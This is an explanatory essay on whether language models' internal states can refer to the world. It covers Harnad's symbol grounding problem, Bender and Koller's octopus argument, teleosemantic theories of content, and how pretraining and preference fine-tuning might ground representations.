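# How Preference Fine-Tuning and Next-Token Pretraining Could Ground Representations in Language Models

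## The grounding problem and how language models are trained

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. In the simplest case, a model learns only from text. When such a model processes a sentence about a dog, it converts the word "dog" into a list of numbers and computes further lists from it, which help determine what it writes next. The grounding problem is the question of what, if anything, these numbers are about. They may be only about the word "dog", including which words tend to appear near it and which sentences it fits, or some of them may be about the animals themselves.

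Philosophers put the question in terms of internal representations. An internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. The representation's content is what it is about, which determines when it is accurate. For example, a state with the content that the dog is asleep is accurate if the dog is asleep and inaccurate if the dog is awake.

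Extrinsic meaning depends on an interpreter. If ants crossing a patch of sand happen to trace the letters d, o and g, the marks have meaning only because someone reads them as a word for an animal. Intrinsic meaning is meaning that a state or an output has whether or not anyone interprets it. A woman's thought that her dog is hungry has intrinsic meaning, since it is about the dog even if nobody else ever hears of it. A chatbot's sentences have extrinsic meaning, because people read them and take them to be about things. The dispute is over whether those sentences, and the states that produce them, also have intrinsic meaning.

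### The Chinese dictionary

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) raised the grounding problem for symbolic artificial intelligence in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. A symbolic program manipulates arbitrary tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. People can interpret the whole system as being about something, but Harnad argued that this interpretation comes from the meanings in their own heads, as it does when they read the marks in a printed book.

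Harnad asked his readers to imagine someone learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one unknown string of characters, finds other unknown strings, looks those up in turn, and never finds out what any of them means. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. The task is very hard but possible for a learner who already speaks another language. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way by drawing on a first language, experience of the world, and guesses about what an ancient people was likely to write about. Harnad thought the task was impossible for a learner who has no language at all, and he thought a purely symbolic model of the mind was in this position.

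Harnad remarked in a 1990 footnote that someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone would face the same problem with the entire body of Chinese literature instead. The remark has become more important since then, because a language model in its first phase of training is in roughly that position, with a good part of the written internet to learn from.

Harnad thought the problem could be solved through the senses. People learn from experience to recognise horses by sight and attach the name "horse" to the features that reliably distinguish them, and they learn "stripes" the same way. The description "horse with stripes" then lets them recognise a zebra the first time they see one, and the word "zebra" gets its connection to the world from the two simpler words. Harnad also thought the problem mattered for models of the human mind, which have to account for intrinsic meaning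 because human thoughts have it. Engineers have no reason to require intrinsic meaning in a program that does useful work without it, though he suspected that grounding might improve robotics and machine vision.

### Tokens, vectors and activations

Language models work differently from the programs Harnad had in mind. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, an ordered list of real numbers. At the start, the vector for "dog" is the same in "a barking dog" and "a hot dog". The network then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind almost all large language models, each layer uses a mechanism called attention to add information from earlier positions to the vector at each position. After a few layers, the vector for "dog" therefore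 differs between the two phrases.

These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The model computes them as it processes a text, so they differ from one text to another. The parameters are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. They change during training but stay fixed during ordinary use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has more than a hundred billion parameters. When philosophers ask whether anything inside a model represents dogs, they are usually asking about patterns of activation.

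After the last layer the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of which one comes next. Training compares the forecast with the token that did come next. For a text made up of the tokens x₁ to x_T, the next-token loss is

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token in view of everything before it. Suppose the text is "The dog wagged its tail" and the model has processed all but the last word. If it gave "tail" a probability of 0.5, this position adds about 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If it gave "tail" only 0.01, the position adds about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and the process repeats over hundreds of billions of words. The formula contains tokens and probabilities, and no term for any animal.

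As a side effect of this training, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors close together, so "dog" is near "puppy" and both are far from "mortgage". The vectors are therefore not arbitrary in the way that the symbols of older programs were. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's difficulty still arises. A vector's position reflects how a word relates to other words, and however many of these relations a model captures, they don't explain how any vector connects with a dog. They call this the vector grounding problem. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in 2026, argues that a model trained on text alone can have states that are about the world beyond language.

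Harnad's position on networks has changed less than it first appears. In 1990 he counted it among the strengths of neural networks that they escape the symbol grounding problem, so long as they do not aspire to be symbol systems. But the networks he described learned names from the patterns that objects produce on the senses, and a network that learns from text receives no such patterns. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), his reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Harnad did not exempt language models from the problem. He wrote that vectors are mathematical symbols and that a computer can carry out vector algebra without understanding what the symbols stand for. Whether vectors "really" are symbols matters little here, since both parties agree that a system that only relates words to words has not yet connected those words to the world.

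### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that language models are stuck in this position comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. Meaning is then a set of pairs (e, i) of an expression and an intent, and understanding is the recovery of i from e. Intents concern something outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a change in a room. Bender and Koller argue that a learner that receives only the expressions has too little information to work out the pairs.

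In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus, O, taps the underwater cable. O is highly intelligent and very good at detecting statistical patterns, but knows no English and has never observed either island. Over time, O learns to predict how B will respond to A, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. A next sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. O cannot give her a useful answer.

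Bender and Koller use the story to make a prediction about behaviour and a claim about what can be learned from form. They predict that O's language will sooner or later diverge from that of a speaker who knows what the words refer to. When they gave the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" The prediction now looks wrong, since any current chatbot will produce sensible advice about bears and sticks. But the claim about learning does not depend on O's failure. O's advice might be excellent and still be about bears only because A reads it that way. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026), who regards the vector grounding problem as unsolved, concludes that no purely linguistic test could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently strong command of words. If he is right, what chatbots say cannot settle whether their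 words are grounded, and the case for grounding has to rest on how a model's internal states came about and what they do.

Bender and Koller's octopus argument applies to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They say explicitly that it does not cover systems that learn from something more, such as dialogues in which someone has marked where communication succeeded. Most chatbots are later trained on human judgements of their answers, so they fall outside this definition, and the argument leaves open whether they learn some meaning from that training. It still applies in full against the claim that next-token prediction alone could be enough to learn meaning.

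Even there, the argument has a weakness, which a second thought experiment reveals. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then asking it to execute one. The request seems absurd. But colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short passages that state which output a program should give for which input. Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but reply that its developers would need to build in an ability to identify and interpret them. Whether a model would need this built-in ability is an empirical question, and ordinary text also contains many passages that record what happened when somebody did something.

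### Five things called grounding

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "grounding". Coelho Mollo and Millière found it used in five different ways in philosophy, psychology and language technology.

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing in the world that it is about | a map of Paris and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "football" and the feel of a kick |
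| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried male" |
| Communicative | one speaker's interpretation and another's | a listener asks for a garbled remark again, until both have the same dog in mind |
| Epistemic | an expression and stored information | MYCIN, a medical program, looks up a patient's symptoms in its base of rules |

They argue by elimination that only referential grounding can connect words to the world. Relational grounding connects words only to other words, as a dictionary does. Epistemic grounding relies on a database, whose entries must already be about something if they are to help. Communicative grounding requires speakers to align their interpretations, which they can do only if their mental states already have content. Words such as "and" and "or", unlike "dog", may be a small exception, because their meaning may consist entirely in the inferences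 they permit. A model that has learned those inferences from text may then have their full meaning.

Sensorimotor grounding is hard to dismiss because it was Harnad's solution and it fits common sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that it ties a word such as "dog" to an image in the same system, but doesn't explain what makes the image represent a dog. One could answer that the image resembles a dog. They reply that resemblance would then explain what the image represents, and resemblance is a candidate for referential grounding.

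This seems right as a point about the concept, but it does less damage to Harnad's position than it might appear to. His 1990 paper says that a sensory image by itself no more means its object than the picture in a camera does. It also describes a causal connection from objects to the senses, together with internal changes that build up over a history of interacting with those objects. Harnad agreed in 2023 that the whole problem is about referents, but he disagrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about how a system can connect to them. For him, a word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the things it refers to, as most people can with apples. Other words can be learned through language, and he estimates that about a thousand directly grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But those thousand can't be grounded through words alone, and a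 model that only processes text has no other way to ground them. Congenitally blind people learn a great deal about colour from what others tell them, which Harnad thinks is possible because their other direct experience grounds enough of their vocabulary for them to learn the rest through language. The disagreement is about whether a system that has never directly encountered anything can refer to things through other people's words.

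### From pretraining to preference fine-tuning

Developers train a chatbot in phases, each starting from the parameters the previous one produced. The first phase is pretraining, the next-token prediction described above, which produces a base model that continues text. If a user types "How many teeth does an adult dog have?", the base model may well respond with another quiz question, because one question often follows another on web pages.

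Instruction tuning comes next. Developers collect instructions paired with suitable responses and train the model to predict those responses. The calculation is similar to the one used in pretraining, but the dataset is much smaller and carefully chosen. Afterwards, the model tends to answer the question about teeth.

In preference fine-tuning, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, using criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. For example, one response might correctly say that an adult dog has 42 teeth, while the other says 28. Training then makes responses like the preferred one more probable and responses like the rejected one less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this by training a separate model of the judges' preferences, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons directly. Instruction tuning gives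 the model examples to imitate, whereas preference fine-tuning also gives it responses to avoid.

Pretraining and preference fine-tuning differ in what counts as success. In pretraining, the right token is the one that came next in the text, whether or not the text is true. If a web page contains the false sentence "Adult dogs have 28 teeth", the loss falls when the model predicts "28". In preference fine-tuning, a judge who prefers the more accurate of two answers applies a standard that depends on the facts about dogs, at least when the judge knows or checks them.

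### What a grounded state would not amount to

The claim that some states in a language model are referentially grounded is weaker than it may seem. Coelho Mollo and Millière take no position on whether models understand language, have beliefs or know what their words mean. In a Brains Blog post about the paper, they add that a system can have states with content without having a mind or being conscious. For example, on the theories of content that the two philosophers rely on, the activity of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges represents edges, though nobody supposes that these neurons understand what an edge is.

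Some of the opposition to the paper is aimed at the larger claim. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting under the post, objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this as a point about understanding, but it is a more serious objection to a theory of content. If every reliable correlation were enough for reference, reference would be nearly everywhere, so their account requires more than correlation. Harnad wrote in 2023 that he did not really know what "intrinsic meaning" means, although he had used the phrase himself in 1990. He denies that words mean anything *to* a language model. Meaning something to the model is a stronger condition than the model having states with content, so he and the two philosophers are partly answering different questions.

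Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and a selection process, such as learning, kept the state because it does. They argue that preference fine-tuning can produce such states, because when people reward answers for being true, training selects internal states that help the model get the facts right. They propose more tentatively, and only for limited domains, that pretraining alone can also produce them, because keeping track of the situation a text describes can be the most efficient way to predict its next token.

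## What makes an internal state refer to something

The word "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that thoughts can't get their content this way, because each thought would need another thought to give it meaning, and the explanation would never end. So at least some internal states must have content of their own. To explain how, philosophers look for relations between a state and the world that don't already involve meaning, such as cause and effect.

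Coelho Mollo and Millière take their main example from the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Some neurons there become active when an edge appears at a particular place in front of the viewer, such as the outline of a dog against a wall. Neurons in later areas detect whole shapes and get part of their content from these edge detectors. No earlier representations supply the edge detectors with content, so their content has to come from some connection with the edges themselves.

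### Information

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, so the two tend to occur together. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines information of this kind as mutual information, which measures how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. H(X | Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y. Suppose a forest has a fire on half of all days. A ranger with no other evidence faces one bit of uncertainty about whether there is a fire, as with a coin toss. If smoke is visible on 90% of days with a fire and 10% of days without one, looking for smoke reduces her uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so the smoke carries about 0.53 bits of information about the fire. If smoke were equally common on both kinds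 of day, it would carry none.

Edge detectors carry information about edges in the same sense. But every effect carries information about its cause, so carrying information is not enough for reference. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the streets carry as much information about the map as the map does about the streets, yet the streets don't represent the map.

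Easily found correlations are also a practical problem in large neural networks. Some researchers have found that different models organise their activations more similarly as they grow, and have inferred that the models are converging on the structure of reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that similarity between two models can't establish what either model's states are about. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed mathematically that opportunities for chance correlation increase as models get larger. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared.

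### Use

The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age. Martínez (2025) notes in *Mental Representation* that a passer-by can count them, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The same reasoning answers the thermometer example that a commentator raised as an objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. The height of the mercury carries information about temperature, but people, not the thermometer, use that information.

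A theory of content must therefore require that the system itself uses the state, and uses it because of the information it carries. In Yetman's example of the map of Toronto, a walker who consults the map to find a street uses its information about the city, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses the map but not its information. One way to tell these uses apart is to swap two street names on the map, which would make the walker turn at the wrong corner but wouldn't affect how the milk soaks in. The requirement also excludes the ink's information about what the factory had in stock, because nothing the walker does depends on it.

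Edge detectors meet this condition, since later areas of the brain use their activity to work out shapes and find food. But carrying information and being used are not enough to explain how a state can be wrong. Suppose a state in a woman's brain becomes active when she sees a dog and also, in poor light, when she sees a horse. In both cases she uses the state, perhaps by reaching for a dog biscuit. If the state represents whatever makes it active, it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and it was right about the horse. Any apparent mistake can be counted as part of the content in this way, so the state is never wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

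Real visual systems make mistakes. The Kanizsa triangle is a drawing of three black discs, each with a wedge missing, arranged so that the missing wedges form the corners of a triangle. Viewers see a bright triangle with sharp sides, even though much of each side runs across blank paper. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this as edge-detecting neurons becoming active without an edge. To call that an error, we need a reason to say that the neurons represent edges, rather than either edges or gaps between notched discs.

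An internal state can represent something other than its most common cause. An animal that flees from every rustling bush may do better than one that waits for proof, since a false alarm wastes a little energy, while a missed predator can kill it. The state that makes the animal flee could be wrong nine times out of ten and still represent predators, because the animal has that state to help it avoid them.

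### Functions

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. The noise is useful to doctors, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On the selected-effects theory of function, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe as the dominant view, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because doing so helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A heart that has stopped pumping still has this function, which is why a doctor can say that something is wrong with it. This standard comes from the history of selection, regardless of what anybody wants from hearts.

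Teleosemantic theories apply the same idea to content. They differ in detail, but they all make what a state represents depend on its function, or on the function of the mechanisms that produce and use it. Edge detectors have the function of detecting edges because earlier animals benefited from neurons that responded to edges. When these neurons respond to the illusory edges of the Kanizsa triangle, they fail to perform that function, and so they misrepresent. Healthy neurons can fail in this way because the drawing is unlike most of what the visual system evolved to deal with.

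Language models don't evolve by natural selection, so the argument about them depends on whether learning can also create functions. Most teleosemanticists think it can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Fred Dretske appealed to conditioning, in which an animal learns from reward, and David Papineau to learning more generally. Justin Garson has proposed a broader notion of selection that requires only that a process keep some items and lose others, even if none of them copies itself. This matters because training usually adjusts a single network repeatedly and doesn't breed a population of networks. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that training is more clearly a kind of learning than the right kind of selection. They add that a model's developers also select among designs, as the makers of other artefacts do.

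On Yetman's definition, a state can count as a representation even if it can't be wrong. Someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways can manage with a map that is right only about the highways. Yetman concludes that accuracy doesn't explain success by itself and needn't be part of the definition. The examples do show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But to call the driver's map mostly wrong, one already has to know what it is a map of. Yetman can leave open what a model's states should be checked against because he takes no position on whether language models represent only features of text or also the wider world. Coelho Mollo and Millière do take a position, so they need an account of what would make a state accurate.

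Coelho Mollo and Millière write that philosophers of cognitive science have largely reached a consensus on the key ingredients of content. That overstates the agreement, at least about the role of selection. Some philosophers think that a part's function is whatever it currently contributes to the workings of the whole system, regardless of its history. Others object that selection-based accounts imply that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by accident, would have no thoughts about anything. Tyler Burge has argued that standard teleosemantics implies that too many systems have representations. Someone who agrees with any of these critics could accept everything Coelho Mollo and Millière say about training and still doubt that it gives a model's states content.

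### Where the theories differ

Dretske starts from a strict notion of information, which he calls indication. A state indicates a condition only if, given the state and normal background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold. Indication therefore can't be mistaken. Dretske allows for misrepresentation by holding that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function.

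Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of certain marine bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. One could say that the magnets misrepresented where the oxygen-poor water is, or that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant condition only if it can learn new ways of detecting it, because then no fixed list of nearer signals could describe what the state has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this seems to rule out representations in innate sensory systems, and that Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement. He still thought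 learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

Ruth Millikan puts more weight on how a state is used. In her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and evolution or learning has fitted the two to each other. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slap represents danger because diving at the sound helped earlier beavers survive when there was danger at that place and time. The signal can be unreliable, as long as it was right often enough for the beavers that responded to it to benefit. Many readers take Millikan to mean that the consumer alone determines content, though she rejects this interpretation and has given the producer a larger role in her later work.

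In Karen Neander's producer-based theory, a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. The eye responds to a dog by responding to the light the dog reflects. Neander argues that the resulting state represents the dog rather than the light, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the dog, and not the other way round. Her theory covers sensory states and doesn't extend to concepts in general.

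Shea begins with outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that have been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback or by contributing to the system's own survival. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the robustness condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. Internal states have content when they help to produce such outcomes through relations to the world that the system can exploit. These relations may be correlations or structural correspondences, in which relations among the states match relations among things in the world, as on a map. Because the theory doesn't require a system to divide neatly into producers and consumers, it is the easiest of the four to apply to a transformer, where many layers both produce states and use them. It also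 allows functions to come from learning or design, and sets aside conscious states and full-blown beliefs, which Coelho Mollo and Millière don't attribute to language models either.

### What the frog's detector represents

When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, cells in its visual system become active and the frog shoots out its tongue. In a pond, the object is often a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter flicks past. Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the activity of those cells represents.

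| If the detector represents | Response to a fly | Response to an edible beetle | Response to a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| flies | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| food | correct | correct | mistaken |
| small, dark, moving things | correct | correct | correct |

Philosophers call this the problem of content determinacy. Selection doesn't obviously solve it, because all three descriptions fit the detector's history. Fodor imagined a pond in which every fly is small, dark and moving, and nothing else is. A frog there benefits equally from snapping at flies and from snapping at small, dark, moving things. Neander pointed out that the difficulty remains even if these properties don't always occur together, because selection works through a chain of effects. The detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them, which fed the frog, which helped it reproduce.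 Each effect helps explain why frogs still have the detector.

Millikan argues that the signal from the frog's detector represents food. The consumer of the signal is the mechanism that moves the tongue. This mechanism's job is to feed the frog, and in the past it did that job when the signal coincided with something edible. Critics have replied that an infected fly doesn't help the frog, and neither does a healthy fly when a crow is nearby, so by the same reasoning the detector should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answers that the frog's eyes receive no signals that carry such specific information, so its visual system can't have the function of tracking it.

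Paul Pietroski raised a different objection with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation gives some of these colour-blind creatures a brain state that responds to red and that they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise, and so escape predators called snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from the snorf. Millikan's theory implies that the brain state represents the absence of snorf, even though a kimu would walk up to a red flag surrounded by them. Millikan accepts this implication, but Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously represent red.

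Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wants and, for the same reason, implies that the frog's detector represents small, dark, moving things. The frog's visual system can't detect nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to that. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly and is merely unlucky. Frogs can still misrepresent, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor fly-like. Neander also thinks her answer fits the science of vision better, since researchers generally hold that visual systems represent an object's surface features before anything deeper about it.

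Some philosophers combine the answers and say that the detector represents small, dark, moving food. Others say it represents flies, because belonging to one natural kind explains why these properties so often occur together. Karl Bergman argues that there may be no single right answer. What the detector represents may be vague, and this would matter little if human beliefs don't share the problem.

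### Facts, beliefs and word statistics

PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* names indeterminacy as the main objection to theories of this kind. Coelho Mollo and Millière address it in a footnote, where they dismiss the traditional metaphysical worries as misguided on the grounds that theories of content are scientific theories that explain how systems behave. This is reasonable in the frog's case, because a biologist can describe what the detector responds to, what the tongue does and how the behaviour benefits the frog without deciding whether the detector represents "fly" or "food".

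But scientists also argue about determinacy in ordinary research. Shea gives the example of infants who seem to anticipate what other people will do. Psychologists disagree about whether the infants represent other people's beliefs or just track their behaviour. He notes that such disputes can continue even when everyone agrees on what a creature responds to and how it acts.

The dispute about language models is similar. Suppose a state becomes active when a model processes the sentence "Dogs see only in black and white" but stays inactive for "Dogs have five legs". Many people believe the first sentence, although dogs can tell blue from yellow. The state might track whether a sentence is true, whether people believe it, or whether its words tend to appear together in text. These usually coincide for sentences about dogs, because people generally believe and write true things about familiar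 animals, so a state that correlates with truth usually correlates with the other two as well. But they differ for the sentence about dogs' vision, so the state has misrepresented how dogs see if its function is to track truth, and has worked correctly if its function is to track popular belief or word patterns.

Every candidate for what the frog's state represents is something in the frog's environment, so the state is about the world whichever candidate is right. In a language model, which candidate is right can determine whether a state is about the world at all. A state that tracks how dogs see is about something beyond language. So is a state that tracks what people believe, although it is about people rather than dogs. A state that tracks only which words go together leaves the model on what Harnad calls a merry-go-round, where symbols are connected only to other symbols. Coelho Mollo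 and Millière need a reason to rule out this last candidate, though they don't have to settle every fine distinction between possible contents.

Where one looks for that reason depends on the theory. A follower of Millikan would ask what had to be true for the later layers to succeed during training. A follower of Neander would ask what the earlier layers have the function of responding to, and a model trained on text has only received tokens as input. A follower of Shea would start from the outcomes that training stabilised and ask which relations to the world help explain them.

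Coelho Mollo and Millière combine information, use and selected function. Applied to one candidate content at a time, their account gives a test with three parts. A state in a language model refers to a particular thing if:

1. The state carries information about that thing.
2. The model uses the state because of that information, so that altering the state changes what the model does in a way that fits the information.
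3. Training kept the state because it carried information about that thing, and not only because it carried information about something else that usually goes with it.

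## How text carries information about the world

The first part of the test is whether a state in a language model carries information about something outside language. The arguments from preference fine-tuning and pretraining both require that it does, since training can't keep a state for carrying information that the state doesn't carry. A model that learns only from text has no senses, so any information it has about dogs must have come through people.

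### From a greyhound to an activation

One January a vet examines a shivering greyhound, feels how thin its coat is, and writes on her website that greyhounds need a jacket in cold weather. A developer's software copies the page into a training corpus. During pretraining, the model gives "jacket" a low probability after "greyhounds need a", and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise it. Other people's pages about whippets and huskies lead to other adjustments. When someone later asks the finished model about taking a greyhound out in the snow, the word "greyhound" produces a different pattern of activation than "husky" would, and this pattern makes "jacket" more probable in the answer.

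If greyhounds had thick coats, the vet and other owners would have written different things, and the activation would be different too. The activation varies with coat thickness across breeds, so it carries information about coats. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that text "bears the world's imprint" because the creatures that produce it live in the world.

Some information is lost between the coat and the page. Suppose half of all breeds have thin coats and the vet judges a coat correctly 90% of the time. Her judgement then carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coat, as much as the ranger's smoke did about the fire. If she also writes the opposite of what she means 10% of the time, her page matches the coat 82% of the time and carries only about 0.32 bits. In a chain where each link depends only on the one before, no link can carry more information about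 the coat than an earlier link did.

But a corpus contains many chains that start from the same thing. If three people write about a breed independently, and each is right 82% of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time. A corpus can therefore carry more information about greyhounds than any single page in it. This gain depends on the writers working independently, and people copy from one another. A thousand pages that repeat the old claim that dogs see only in black and white add little information beyond the first page.

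### Why word patterns depend on what they describe

Word order can also carry information. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to iconicity, a resemblance between the form of an expression and what it describes. For example, people usually tell events in the order in which they happened. "She opened the gate and the dog ran out" suggests that the gate opened first, while "The dog ran out and she opened the gate" suggests that the dog found another way out. Because dogs can't leave through a closed gate, the first order should be more common in text, and a model can use that to predict what comes next. Sentences can also reverse the order of events, as in "The dog ran out after she had opened the gate", where "after" and "had" signal the reversal. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that language is iconic only to a limited extent, whereas images are iconic throughout.

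*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) argues that how often two words for places or times occur together depends mostly on how far apart those places or times are. The paper proves that in simple word-vector models these frequencies are enough to arrange places on a curved sheet, like a map, and recurring times in a circle. Its predictions also hold for a range of larger models.

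The vector for a place name can carry information about the place's longitude because it carries information about spelling. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examined static vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. The names of places farther east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the names of places farther west had vectors closer to those of words such as "ucla" and "purdue", which come from American universities. Some individual words correlated with places' coordinates at up to 0.45, although none of them states a coordinate.

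Text can even have the spatial structure of a place that doesn't exist. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) cites a 2012 paper by Louwerse and Benesh with the subtitle "Lord of the rings encodes the spatial structure of middle earth". That structure comes from Tolkien, who kept his characters' journeys consistent with a geography he invented. A map-like arrangement of vectors is therefore not enough to show that a model has information about a real place; the causes of the text must also lead back to that place.

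### Recovering entailment from text

Logical relations between sentences also affect which sentences people write together. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", because the second sentence is true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that a perfect model of text would contain enough information to identify such relations, given certain assumptions about how people choose what to write.

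Their simplest proof uses imaginary speakers who pick sentences at random from everything they believe. If a speaker believes n sentences, she writes x and then y with probability 1/n² if she believes both, and never does so otherwise. She writes x twice with probability 1/n² if she believes x. Across all speakers, the two probabilities differ only if someone believes x without believing y. If every possible set of facts has some speaker who believes it, then

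p(xy) = p(xx) exactly when x entails y.

Real people avoid saying what the listener already knows. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat". The second proof therefore uses speakers who weigh how much a sentence would tell the listener against how costly it is to produce, for example because it is long. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x, end) = p(yy) / p(y, end),

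where "end" means that the text stops there. The equation holds when adding y after x is as redundant as repeating y. To check it by counting, one would need about 10 billion sentences if x and y were four words long, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, one would need about ten million times as many, so a model would have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never encountered.

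Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used collections of sentence pairs in which the first sentence did or didn't entail the second. The models' probabilities distinguished the two kinds of pair well above chance. The original theory predicts that entailed sentences are less probable continuations than non-entailed ones, but on the general collections they were more probable. Sentences with connectives such as "and" and "or" mostly fitted the theory.

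The researchers suspect that the theory failed because people are more redundant than it assumes. In books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. If speakers avoided redundancy, the figure would be at most about 0.001%. One reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added, "Not an orange- a lemon." Other writers ended an argument by stating its conclusion. Repeating things to prevent misunderstanding couldn't explain the reversed result, but the habit of stating conclusions after explanations might. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have estimated some probabilities badly.

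These results are good evidence that word patterns depend on meaning, but they show little about reference. Entailment relates sentences to other sentences, and a model could capture every entailment among sentences about cats without having any connection to cats. The proofs also assume only that speakers write what they believe, so the text carries information about cats only to the extent that the speakers' beliefs about cats depend on the facts.

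### What a model may fail to recover

A model may also fail to learn what could be learned from its training text. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested models on a rare family of constructions that includes the "not to mention" in its title. To understand "The puppy can't climb a step, not to mention a staircase", a reader has to know that a staircase is harder to climb than a step. Models with more than about 400 million parameters were broadly successful at interpreting the constructions. Smaller models failed completely at this, although they handled the constructions' form reliably. During training, models learned the meaning after the form, and they improved on meaning as they learned relevant facts about the world, with the two correlated.

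Other information isn't in the words at all. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derived a limit on how well any system can recover what a speaker means from an utterance alone. They write M for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, and split the uncertainty about meaning into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

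A listener who knows the context still faces the first part, and only the context can resolve the second. For example, a woman with four dogs looks at one of them and tells her husband, "The dog is asleep." He can see which dog she means. Someone who has only the sentence, and no reason to favour any of the four, has two bits of uncertainty about which dog it is. Cheng and Cotterell's limit then implies that no system can identify the dog from the sentence alone more than a quarter of the time, however much text it has learned from.

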